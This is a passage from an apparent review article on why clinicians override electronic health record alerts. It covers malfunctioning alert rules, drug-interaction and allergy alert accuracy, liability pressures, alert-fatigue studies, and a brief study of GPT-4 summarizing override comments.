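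The researchers examined 120 of the 282 rule-based advisories that had appeared between May 2015 and March 2017, choosing those with at least ten comments. For each rule, a reviewer read up to 50 comments and compared them with the rule's logic and the patients' charts. A rule counted as broken if it had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it should not have, and as improvable if it did not take into account an important fact in the chart. The reviewer classed 62 rules as broken and 13 as improvable, and a second researcher checked the classifications. These 75 malfunctioning rules were 27% of the 282.

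The comments often identified the fault. One alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one. One user wrote, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The rule missed carvedilol, a beta blocker, because the drug database listed it under a slightly different class. Another alert called for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, and users pointed out that the cyclosporine was in eye drops.

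A third rule warned of low potassium in patients taking digoxin. It fired whenever the laboratory entered a word, such as "hemolyzed", in place of a number. After the hospital corrected the rule, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

The researchers also looked for a quick way to choose which rules to investigate. Ranking rules by how often users commented was no better than chance. Ranking them by the share of comments that contained irritated words or punctuation put 16 malfunctioning rules in the top 20, and a trained text classifier put 17 there. Malfunctions were so common in the sample that random selection would have found about 12, so the gain was moderate. The hospital chose the simplest option, a daily email of all new comments with the irritated ones highlighted.

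The 27% is the share of rules with at least one confirmed fault, however rare. It doesn't measure how many alerts were wrong, since a faulty rule may work properly for most patients. It also excludes rules that malfunctioned but drew fewer than ten comments.

Reading every comment is hard work at a large hospital. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) asked whether GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, could summarize them. They chose eight alerts, including reminders about flu vaccination and blood clot prevention, and removed one-character entries and other obvious noise. Two physicians and GPT-4 each summarized the remaining 3,919 comments. Five specialists in decision support then rated the summaries on a five-point scale without knowing whether a physician or GPT-4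 had written each one.

The specialists rated GPT-4's summaries as more complete than the physicians' (3.4 versus 2.7) and about equally clear and accurate. Liu and colleagues also describe GPT-4's summaries as significantly more useful, but the scores were 4.0 and 3.9, and the difference did not meet the significance threshold they had set.

In one example, several clinicians had dismissed the blood clot alert because the patient was "ambulatory", meaning able to walk about. GPT-4 interpreted this correctly, while one physician left it out and the other took the word to mean an outpatient clinic. But GPT-4 sometimes produced headings too vague to act on, such as "specific medical circumstances", where a physician had noted that a particular timing check in the alert was inaccurate.

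Liu and colleagues estimated that summarizing a year of comments on 195 alerts would cost only $8.17, but they did not test whether anyone improved an alert after reading the summaries. Summaries also can't include the views of clinicians who left no comments.

When comments are missing, a hospital may have to ask staff directly why they override an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a case at the Mayo Clinic, where overrides of one alert rose sharply in April 2023. The alert warned staff that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. The hospital's dashboards showed the rise but not the reason for it, and a panel of more than thirty experts did not know the alert. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews with clinical staff and managers then linked the rise to the hospital's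 recent decision to stop requiring everyone to wear masks.

### The US rule on feedback data

Federal certification now covers the recording of such comments. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) requires that certified software be able to export users' feedback in a computer-readable format. Each record must contain at least the alert or other intervention, the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The user's feedback is required only "if applicable", so a record without a comment still complies. According to ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), the requirement applies to alerts, warnings and other advice that the software actively presents during clinical work. The same document advises clinicians to agree with their software developers on which actions to record. Two hospitals can therefore both comply even if their lists of reasons differ as much as those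 that Wright and colleagues found.

The rule probably doesn't cover drug-drug and drug-allergy alerts, which researchers have studied most. It describes the interventions it covers as additional to those checks, which have their own certification criterion. A hospital can collect the same data on these alerts, but the feedback requirement doesn't appear to oblige the hospital's software developer to provide that data.

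Most of the changes that ONC finalized in October 2026 take effect on December 27, so the 2025 text still applied in early December. The decision support changes that Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes concern predictive tools such as sepsis scores. Developers of these tools will no longer have to disclose how they built and tested them. This suggests, but does not establish, that the requirement to record feedback on ordinary alerts will continue.

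## The view that the alerts are at fault

Many researchers blame high override rates on the software. They argue that most alerts are wrong for the patient being treated, and that a careful doctor with unlimited time would override nearly as many. In *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) attribute most overrides to alerts with little relevance to the patient's situation. If this view is right, hospitals should correct the alert rules before they ask clinicians to pay more attention.

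### Why rare hazards produce mostly false alerts

Suppose doctors place 10,000 orders, 50 of which are dangerous enough that the doctors should change them. The hospital's alert rule has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the dangerous orders, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it produces no alert for 90% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
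| Alert | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| No alert | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 1,040 alerts are warranted, so the positive predictive value is 4.3%. A doctor who responded correctly to every alert would override 995 of them, or 95.7%. That is higher than the average override rate in any of the published reviews.

Making the rule more sensitive would hardly help. If it caught all 50 dangerous orders, the positive predictive value would rise only to 4.8%, because the 995 false alerts would remain. Raising the specificity to 99% would help much more, cutting false alerts to about 100 and raising the positive predictive value to 31%. For half of the alerts to be warranted, the specificity would have to be slightly above 99.5%.

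The numbers in this example are invented, but hospitals have measured similarly low values. In the Seoul emergency department, Park and colleagues judged only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate. Their sample over-represented frequently overridden alerts, so the appropriate share of all alerts there could be higher.

Rules that use more patient data can do better. *Development and assessment of PharmaCheck* describes a screening tool with 20 rules, most of them combining a drug with an abnormal laboratory result. About 20% of its alerts led to a change of treatment or extra monitoring. The share was 34% for drugs prescribed to patients with kidney failure, but zero for glucose-lowering drugs in patients whose blood sugar was already too low. Those alerts were accurate, but staff were already dealing with the problem in every case.

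### What the rules leave out

According to Chou and colleagues, most commercial interaction alerts rely on simple lookups that seldom account for the dose, how the drug is given, the timing or the patient's condition. Some rules apply to a broad class of drugs without distinguishing between them. Chou and colleagues also cite Seidling and colleagues, who found that more than half of the interaction alerts for statins, which lower cholesterol, were inappropriate because the software did not consider the dose.

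Chou and colleagues tested how many alerts better rules could remove. They selected eight drug interactions whose alerts clinicians at an Arizona hospital often overrode. Drug experts wrote a decision tree for each interaction, using facts such as the dose and the patient's age and blood potassium level. The researchers then applied the trees to three months of the hospital's records. If every overlapping prescription had set off an interruptive alert, there would have been 3,020 alerts, and the new rules would have removed 1,584 of them (52.4%), including all 849 alerts about combining the antidepressant citalopram with other drugs that can disturb the heart rhythm.

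However, the new rules removed only four of the 468 alerts about warfarin and antidepressants, and classed 368 as combinations to avoid. Clinicians had overridden alerts for each of the eight interactions more than 1,000 times in three months. By the experts' standards, some alerts that clinicians routinely overrode concerned real hazards. The study did not measure harm to patients, so the experts could have been too cautious about warfarin or not cautious enough about citalopram.

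Timing caused most of the problems with the "very severe" interaction alerts mentioned earlier, from a teaching hospital in Leuven, Belgium. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, the software searched for interacting drugs from seven days before a new order to seven days after it. If a doctor stopped a patient's heparin-type injections and started a blood-thinning tablet the next day, an alert would warn of an interaction even though the patient never took the two drugs together. Alerts about such pairs of blood thinners made up half of the total, and doctors overrode 92.2% of them, most often giving the reason "no concurrent therapy".

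Pharmacists at the hospital later reviewed many of the overrides. They checked 8,159 that involved two blood thinners, and in 88 of these (1.1%) the patient was actually due to receive both. Nearly a third of the hospital's alerts were about two drugs that can each disturb the heart rhythm, and the software did not check the patient's heart tracing. Pharmacists made a recommendation for 3.7% of the overrides they reviewed in that group, because the tracing was abnormal or missing. Across all drug interactions, they made a recommendation for 453 of 14,320 overrides (3.2%) and judged that the rest needed no action.

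Errors about the route are usually simpler. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, collected nine cases from different health care organizations. A common cause was a rule whose list of drugs included forms that barely reach the bloodstream, such as the cyclosporine eye drops described earlier. In some of the nine cases, the software instead failed to show an alert that the patient needed.

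### Duplicate warnings and outdated allergy entries

Duplicate-drug alerts are often accurate but useless. A hospital doctor may order the same painkiller twice on purpose, once as a regular dose and once as an extra dose for severe pain. Most overridden alerts at the two Riyadh hospitals were duplicate warnings. Alsaidan and colleagues counted 323 alerts there for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, compared with 38 for outpatients. They also cite British and American outpatient studies in which duplicate warnings were the most common type of alert.

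Allergy alerts depend on the patient's allergy list, which may be years old. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 allergy alerts shown to prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. The alerts concerned only 9,111 patients, an average of 11 alerts each.

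In just 9.7% of the alerts, the prescriber had ordered the same drug listed in the patient's allergy record. The rest came from matches between related drugs, such as codeine for a patient with an entry for morphine. Opioids accounted for more than half of the alerts. Many of the entries probably did not describe allergies, since nausea and vomiting, which are usually side effects, made up 31% of the reactions listed in the overridden alerts.

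Masud and colleagues then checked whether the patients had received the drug before. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received it before, and in 52%, the patient had received it after someone had entered the allergy in the record. In 56%, the patient later received the drug again under a new order. The researchers suggest that software could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts on these grounds.

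For that estimate, the researchers assumed that patients who had received a drug had tolerated it. They did not check for bad reactions, and they acknowledge that a drug such as the antibiotic vancomycin can cause a reaction in someone who has tolerated it before. The lower figure is more persuasive because it excludes patients whose allergy entry may have been added after they reacted to the drug.

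Prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" for only 469 overrides, fewer than one in 200. An incorrect entry keeps producing alerts until somebody corrects it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of 69 articles, lists incomplete and inaccurate allergy records as its first main finding.

Other parts of the record can be hours out of date. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), clinical leaders said that staff often enter abnormal vital signs some time after measuring them. A rule that depends on those measurements can't respond to the patient's condition as it changes.

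### Rules that malfunction

An alert rule can also stop working as its designers intended. Rules identify drugs, tests and diagnoses by codes, so a rule may start to apply to the wrong patients when the codes change. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar faults across organizations and record systems. The causes included updated codes, software upgrades and moving rules between computing environments. Other rules were faulty from the start because their developers misunderstood the clinical problem or built the rule incorrectly.

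Some malfunctions stop an alert from appearing. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, this happened to a reminder to monitor thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug, after another system changed the drug's internal identifier. Clinicians can't override or complain about an alert that never appears, so override data don't help find this kind of fault.

Even a closely watched alert can have many faults. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in the kidney disease alert that Samal and colleagues studied, most of them caused by errors in its design or construction. The researchers traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and chart review, which few hospitals could do for every rule they use.

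The Mayo Clinic therefore tried to screen all of its roughly 1,500 interruptive alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes how a small team ranked the alerts, excluding interaction and allergy alerts, by how often hospital staff overrode them in the first half of 2023. The team also looked for alerts whose numbers had suddenly changed. It then showed the worst-performing alerts to the clinic's expert panel, which discussed why each alert existed and why staff overrode it.

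The alert with the most overrides reminded staff to verify the medicines a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff took no action 99% of the time. The panel explained that pharmacists and physicians share this task, and that the alert appeared whenever a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. It relied on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's long-term problem list, regardless of the reason for admission. Staff overrode it 98% of the time.

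The panel attributed four of the eight most overridden stable alerts to regulatory requirements. One prompted nurses to complete blood transfusion paperwork, which they could not always do during the encounter. Staff overrode three others, about discharge planning and nutrition, 86% of the time. These may have worked as designed, and the clinic may have kept them partly to demonstrate compliance.

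The Mayo team's method is somewhat circular as evidence that the alerts are at fault, because the team used frequent overrides to decide which alerts were malfunctioning. The panel's explanations are better evidence, since they identify specific mistakes in timing or design. But the panel did not review patients' records, so it could not say how many of the 303,166 reminders were correct.

### Why hospitals keep showing too many alerts

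Fear of lawsuits is one reason software companies and hospitals don't remove useless alerts. If a patient is harmed by a drug combination that the software did not flag, a lawyer can point to the missing warning. A useless alert takes up a few seconds of a doctor's time, and a patient would find it very hard to prove that many such alerts together had caused an injury.

Ridgely and Greenberg explain in *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012) that vendors include almost every drug interaction because their lawyers warn that a missing one could lead to a claim. Many vendors also write contracts that prevent hospitals from changing the severity ratings. Doctors can't attend to every warning, but the software records each one they override, and a patient's lawyer could use that record as evidence of negligence.

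The legal danger may be smaller than vendors think. Ridgely and Greenberg searched a national database of jury verdicts and settlements for cases about drug interactions and found 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against physicians over an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. At that time, no court had applied product liability standards to computer software. Ridgely and Greenberg add that excessive warnings could themselves be grounds for a claim, since a plaintiff might argue that the warnings are a design defect because they make the software useless for safety.

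In *Health Affairs* in 2011, Aaron Kesselheim, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital, and his colleagues similarly argued that vendors could offer fewer and better-chosen warnings without a high risk of litigation. They still recommended stronger government regulation and international guidelines on the most important warnings. Kesselheim said in a Q&A with HealthExec that vendors would be less reluctant to make changes if the government validated their development process. In 2026, Masud and colleagues still listed liability among the obstacles to switching off ineffective alerts.

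A vendor that wanted to include only serious interactions would also have to decide which ones are serious, and the reference databases disagree. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (2026) compared how three databases rated the same interactions involving blood thinners. Micromedex rated 61% of them as major, Drugs.com 22% and Lexicomp 16%.

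Databases also differ over which interactions they list. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found 1,684 interactions across three databases, but only 318 (18.9%) appeared in all three. Stockley's, a British reference work, rated 37% of its interactions as severe, while the Swiss database MediQ rated fewer than 1% as severe. MediQ rated 110 interactions as mild that Stockley's rated as severe.

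National reference works differ just as much. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* compared the *British National Formulary* with France's *Thesaurus*, among others. Only 19% of the interactions rated critical in the *Formulary* were also rated critical in the *Thesaurus*, partly because the two do not list all the same interactions. Even so, when a vendor drops a warning, some respected source will often rate the interaction as severe, which makes the omission harder to defend in court.

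Hospitals also add unnecessary alerts. Information technology staff interviewed for the 2026 study of hospital alerts said that clinicians often ask for interruptive alerts because they don't know about the alternatives. A reminder about urinary catheter care, for example, could appear as a flag in the chart.

### Whether clinicians tell good alerts from bad

If clinicians override alerts because the alerts are irrelevant, they should accept relevant ones more often. The best evidence that they do comes from *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, which examined alerts about NSAIDs based on patients' genes. Prescribers at Sanford Health, an American health system, accepted 63% of the 2,361 alerts, several times the usual rate for drug interaction alerts.

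Acceptance depended strongly on the patient's history. Prescribers accepted nearly all the alerts for patients new to these drugs. For other patients, they accepted 70.8% of alerts if the last prescription was more than 409 days old and 25.1% if it was more recent. Prescribers may have reasoned that a patient who had recently taken the drug without trouble could continue, which would be a sensible use of information that the alert rule did not include. But long-term use increases the danger of bleeding, so the warning is still relevant to patients who have tolerated the drug.

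The alert's design probably raised the acceptance rate. Its default option removed the NSAID order, so a prescriber who clicked through without reading could accept the alert by accident. Removing the drug without ordering another was the most common response, at 43%. Dose changes made up only 2.6% of responses, although the guidelines generally recommend a lower dose for patients whose genes slow the drug's breakdown only moderately. But the default was the same for every patient, so it can't explain why acceptance varied so much with the patient's history.

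Prescribers in Birmingham showed much less sign of distinguishing between allergy alerts. They overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when the hospital had no record of this. They overrode 98.7% of alerts for exact matches with the allergy list, and 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Some patients may have taken the drug safely at another hospital, but prescribers who were weighing each alert would probably have treated these groups more differently. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that prescribers may override most interruptive alerts automatically.

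The acceptance of the genetic alerts is also weak evidence of whether prescribers would notice a rare warranted alert among hundreds of false ones. Sanford's prescribers received only about 42 of these alerts a month across the health system, so the alerts were unfamiliar to most of them. A warranted allergy alert in Birmingham would have looked much like the other 101,491 that year.

The Leuven results allow a more direct check, because the pharmacists' reviews give some idea of which alerts mattered. Doctors overrode 92.4% of alerts about a drug combined with another that speeds up its breakdown, and the same share of alerts about the most common pairing of two blood thinners. Pharmacists recommended a change or extra monitoring in 19 of the 107 overrides they reviewed for the first group (17.8%), but in only 1.1% of those they reviewed for the second. Doctors were therefore no more likely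 to change an order in response to the group of alerts that mattered far more often.

When the Leuven hospital surveyed its doctors, 56 chose the blood-thinner alert as least useful and 53 chose it as one of the most useful. Both opinions are understandable, because nearly all of these alerts were false, but in the 88 cases where the patient was due to receive both drugs, a doctor had typed a reason and entered a password to override the warning. When pharmacists pointed out the problem, the doctors accepted their advice in all 88 cases.

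## The view that clinicians stop paying attention

Many researchers argue that clinicians who dismiss hundreds of alerts stop reading them, and then dismiss the warranted ones too. This could explain why doctors in Leuven overrode the 88 blood-thinner warnings that were correct. Poor alert rules can explain why clinicians override so many alerts, but not why they overrode these.

Someone who holds this view can accept that most alerts are useless. Even a rule with a positive predictive value of 5% produces some warranted alerts, and a doctor who no longer reads alerts will miss them. Better rules might not help much if the doctor has already lost the habit of reading alerts. Fatigue may also spread from one kind of alert to another. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* raises the possibility that fatigue from allergy alerts makes clinicians less responsive to interaction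 alerts.

### False alarms and "cry wolf"

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, first described this problem in other settings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) summarize this research in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. People respond less to an alarm that is often false because they learn, consciously or not, that it is unreliable. Frequent false alarms can also make people worse at the task they were doing by dividing their attention.

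One possible explanation is probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as a response is warranted. In the earlier example of 10,000 orders, 45 of the 1,040 alerts were warranted, or 4.3%. A doctor who acted on 4.3% of the alerts without reading them would change about 45 orders. Only about two of those orders would be dangerous, and the doctor would override the other 43 warranted alerts.

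Hospitals have seen the effect with bedside monitors. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, a US government primer, cites a 2011 Boston Globe investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff not responding properly to monitor alarms. *The Alerts*, a chapter of the physician Robert Wachter's book *The Digital Doctor*, describes deaths that occurred after nurses silenced alarms because they were tired of the noise. The comparison with drug alerts is imperfect, because a doctor can sometimes recognize an irrelevant drug alert from its title, while a nurse can't tell from the sound alone whether a monitor alarm is false.

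### Overload, desensitization and habit

Researchers have proposed three ways clinicians might lose attention. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or mental energy to sort through. If overload is the cause, clinicians would accept fewer alerts when many appear at once or the patient is complicated. KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders* describes a possible case at a children's hospital, where doctors ignored relevant information about how a patient might respond to a drug because it appeared among many warnings about minor risks. The patient had a potentially lethal reaction, but the hospital caught the mistake in time.

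Desensitization means that clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. If this happens, they would accept a new alert most often in its first weeks and less often later, even if the number of other alerts stayed the same. A hospital could then regain some of their attention by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

Baysari and colleagues (2017), in *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, proposed that overriding becomes a habit, in which the clinician sees a familiar cue and repeats the usual response with little conscious intention. If so, clinicians should override very quickly, and each override should make the next more likely. They might also click past an improved alert if its window looked the same as before. Baysari and colleagues objected to using the override rate to measure an alert's usefulness, because this assumes that clinicians read the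 alert and found it irrelevant.

These mechanisms can work together, because an overloaded doctor may rely more on habit. They are also hard to observe, because logs seldom record whether anyone read an alert, and Ray and colleagues found that researchers have no well-defined criteria for alert fatigue. Most studies therefore test for the override rates or response times that each mechanism would be expected to produce.

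### Whether clinicians accept fewer alerts when they receive more

Ancker and colleagues tested for overload and desensitization using records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centers in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, about things such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders.

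Each extra reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four and about 10% at five. About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same reminder for the same patient that year. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance.

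Workload made no clear difference to how often clinicians accepted reminders. Those with more visits per year than the median accepted 21.8%, and the rest accepted 20.6%. But visits per year are a crude measure of pressure, since a part-time clinician can have few visits and still be rushed every working day.

One result contradicts the overload theory. After adjustment for other factors, each additional drug alert per visit was associated with a 91% rise in reminder acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs they take, explains this result. If so, differences between patients could also explain some of the results that support the theory.

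Cause and effect may also run in the other direction. A clinician who gives an overdue vaccination gets rid of the reminder, but one who overrides it will probably see it again at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would therefore receive more of them, and more repeats, even if receiving more had no effect on their attention.

The study provides little evidence about drug alerts, which are at the center of the dispute. Physicians accepted only 0.2% of them and nurse practitioners 0.9%, and the median clinician accepted none. Repeats had a similar estimated effect, but acceptance could hardly fall any further, so the data do not allow a fair test. The alerts may have been so poor that clinicians had no reason to accept them, or clinicians may have stopped reading them before the study began.

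Ancker and colleagues also cite smaller studies that support the overload explanation. Miller and colleagues had experts identify inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts, and found that these overrides were associated only with the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This is more direct evidence than a high override rate because clinicians should have heeded these alerts. In a randomized trial outside prescribing, Baseman and colleagues sent public health messages by email, fax or text, and each extra message per week cut the odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. However, neither the 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues nor the later study by Bryant and colleagues found a link between the number of alerts and the override rate.

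### Why prescribers with more alerts may override more

Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, found that prescribers who received many kidney-function alerts overrode a much larger share of them than those who received few. They examined 4,120 alerts from 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. The 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the other 544 had an average override rate of 70%.

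The kidney alerts alone can hardly have overloaded anyone. The 40 prescribers received almost half of them, an average of roughly 50 each over three years, or between one and two a month. Any fatigue would have to come mainly from the system's other alerts, which were far more numerous.

A simpler explanation is that the prescribers had different patients. Suppose all doctors override 90% of alerts for patients with long-standing kidney disease and 60% for everyone else. A doctor who gets 80% of alerts from the first group will override 84% overall, and one who gets 20% from that group will override 66%. Their rates differ by 18 points even though both doctors respond to the same patient in the same way.

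Renewals could widen the gap, since repeated alerts about the same decision raise the override rate. Most of the overrides that Cho's team reviewed were for renewed prescriptions.

Cho and colleagues also checked 289 overrides against patients' records. They judged 28.4% of overrides appropriate among the 25 prescribers with the highest override rates, and 31.6% among ten others who had also received more than 20 alerts. If the heaviest overriders had stopped reading alerts, a noticeably larger share of their overrides should have been inappropriate.

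However, the heaviest overriders also had more chances to make mistakes, because they overrode 95.0% of their alerts, compared with 78.9% for the others. Combining these rates with the reviewers' judgements gives about 68 inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts for the heaviest overriders and 54 for the others. By that measure, the heaviest overriders did miss more hazards, though the comparison group was small and also made many inappropriate overrides.

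### Whether attention fades over time

Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitization by following six reminders that the health centers introduced during the study. If clinicians were becoming desensitized, acceptance should have been highest at the start and then declined. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for patients over 65 followed that pattern, and its decline may have another explanation, because patients seen late in the season were more likely to have had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the other three had no clear trend.

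Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find a decline. They tracked 178 physicians randomly assigned to receive alerts about a clinical trial that was recruiting participants. Over 36 weeks, the physicians' response rate fell from about 50% to 35%. Ancker and colleagues describe the decline as 2.7% per week, but Health Data Management, a trade publication, reported it as 2.7% every two weeks. The two-week figure fits better, since 18 such falls would take the response rate from 50% to about 31%, whereas 36 would take it to 19%.

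Physicians' referrals to the trial fell faster, from about 33% to 9%. Some of that decline may have been reasonable, because physicians could already have referred their willing patients and learned which others weren't interested. Random assignment doesn't rule this out, because the decline occurred over time within the group that received the alerts.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The New York clinicians already received about three reminders per visit, so they may have been paying little attention to reminders before the six new ones appeared. Acceptance of the new reminders would then have started low and had less room to fall. Six reminders are also too few to show that desensitization never happens.

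*Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* tracked how much each doctor's override rate changed over 18 months at a Korean hospital. Rates increased more among doctors who received more alerts, and more among trainees and fellows than among faculty. Lasting differences between doctors' patients are less of a problem because the study compares each doctor's later rate with their earlier one. But a change in a doctor's patients during the study could still raise that doctor's rate.

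The longest record covers allergy alerts. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2016), in *Rising drug allergy alert overrides in electronic health records*, analysed 611,192 of the most common alerts at two Boston teaching hospitals from 2004 to 2013. The override rate rose from 83.3% to 87.6%. The hospitals made only small additions to their allergy rules then, so a major rule change can't explain the rise.

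Opioids accounted for 48% of the alerts, a larger share than in earlier studies at one of the hospitals. Clinicians overrode 88.7% of opioid alerts and about 84% of the rest, so the larger opioid share can explain only a small part of the rise in the override rate. Even a 20-point increase in that share would have raised the overall rate by only about one point.

Repetition could matter more, since clinicians overrode 77.4% of first-time alerts and 89.7% of repeats. The gap is consistent with desensitization, but repeated allergy alerts also tend to be less informative. Half of the recorded override reasons were that the patient had already tolerated the drug, which is more likely to be true the second time an alert appears.

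The Boston clinicians must still have been looking at some alerts, because their override rates varied widely with the drug ordered. When a patient's allergy list included Percocet, a painkiller that contains oxycodone, they overrode 98% of alerts about injectable hydromorphone, a related opioid, but only 37% of alerts about orders for the same ingredients as Percocet.

Clinicians seem to have paid less attention to the severity of the reaction. When the drug matched the allergy entry exactly, they overrode 74.1% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 75.1% of alerts about milder ones. They may have read the drug's name and skipped the rest, or doubted that the entries were right.

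### Whether overriding becomes a habit

Baysari and her colleagues developed the habit theory partly from watching doctors on ward rounds. About half of the medication orders triggered at least one alert, and the doctors rarely read them. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022), which tested the theory on a larger scale, cites another study by Baysari's team in which senior doctors read 17% of their alerts and junior doctors read 78%.

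That test used 66,049 alerts shown to 1,152 physicians on a hospital campus in Singapore between March 2017 and December 2018. The alert appeared when a physician opened the record of a patient who had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. Physicians could order the catheter's removal, record why the patient still needed it, or dismiss the alert. They dismissed 91.2% of the alerts, including 72.5% within three seconds and 13% within one second, which is hardly long enough to read anything. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a physician's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

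The researchers also gave each physician a score for the strength of the habit, using the formula

H(t+1) = H(t) + α[a(t) − H(t)]

Here H(t) is the score before an alert, and a(t) is 1 if the physician dismisses that alert and 0 otherwise. The learning rate, α, sets how far each response moves the score. Every physician started at zero because the alert was new. With a learning rate of 0.1, one dismissal raises the score to 0.1, a second raises it to 0.19, and ten in a row raise it to 0.65.

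Physicians were more likely to dismiss an alert when their score was high. An increase of one standard deviation in the score was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissal, depending on the learning rate. The analysis compared each physician with the same physician at other times, so the result isn't just due to some physicians dismissing more alerts than others.

The way the alert worked also makes habit plausible. A physician who had decided to keep the catheter could stop the alert for that patient by recording a reason. Physicians often dismissed it instead, and on average each saw it about eight times for the same patient. Still, a physician who opened the record to check a blood test might reasonably have left the decision about the catheter to a colleague. The score is essentially a running average of past dismissals, so a period of covering other doctors' patients could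 raise the score and also lead to more dismissals, even if no habit had formed.

The New York data have the same ambiguity. If a clinician overrode a drug alert the first time, the chance of overriding a repeat for the same patient was 99.9%, compared with 58.4% if the clinician had accepted the first alert. Habit could explain this pattern, but so could a good reason for the first override that still applied when the alert repeated.

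An experiment can separate these explanations better, because the researchers control which alerts people see. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, asked 127 university students to enter 60 fictional drug orders. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, and either few or many of the alerts were relevant. All the students then entered another 20 orders, which triggered the same ten alerts, five of them relevant.

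Students who had dealt with 48 alerts in the first part spent a median of 10.2 seconds on each alert in the second, compared with 15.6 seconds for students who had dealt with only six. But they were about as accurate, responding correctly to 86.2% of the alerts, compared with 86.7%. The difference in speed could simply be due to practice.

Contrary to the "cry wolf" idea, the share of relevant alerts in the first part of the experiment did not affect the students' speed or accuracy. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students never learned how reliable the alerts were, because nobody told them whether their responses were right. They note that hospital doctors rarely get such feedback either. However, the students made more mistakes when they should have cancelled the order than when they should have overridden the alert, which may mean that they had come to favour overriding. A single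 session with students can't reproduce years of prescribing, so the experiment is weak evidence against a long-term decline in attention.

### What junior doctors say about it

For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Several described clearing alerts as something very like a habit. One compared it to "whack-a-mole", and another said constant repetition had a "boy who cried wolf" effect. Some had broken the habit after making a mistake or changing roles, but it tended to return.

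The doctors said they sometimes did not notice an alert at all. At other times they recognized it from its title, colour or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest. They also said some alerts took so much effort to understand that they eventually gave up and clicked past them.

Many of the doctors who dismissed alerts as soon as they recognized them did not feel fatigued and thought they were being efficient. They may often have been right, so some of the very fast dismissals in Singapore may not have been failures of attention. But a doctor who relies on appearance may mistake one alert for another. One participant said that allergy and interaction alerts often looked the same and took longer to tell apart.

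Participants objected to alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time, which broadly agrees with the New York results. They rarely blamed the number of alerts alone. They also described copying colleagues. New doctors saw others skip alerts and learned that this was normal, so some may have started overriding alerts automatically before they had seen enough to tire of them.

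Some of the doctors had seen patients miss doses or receive prescriptions for drugs they were allergic to, and linked this to alert fatigue. Interviews can't show how often this happens, and people can't report alerts they never noticed.

### When the person at the keyboard isn't the one deciding

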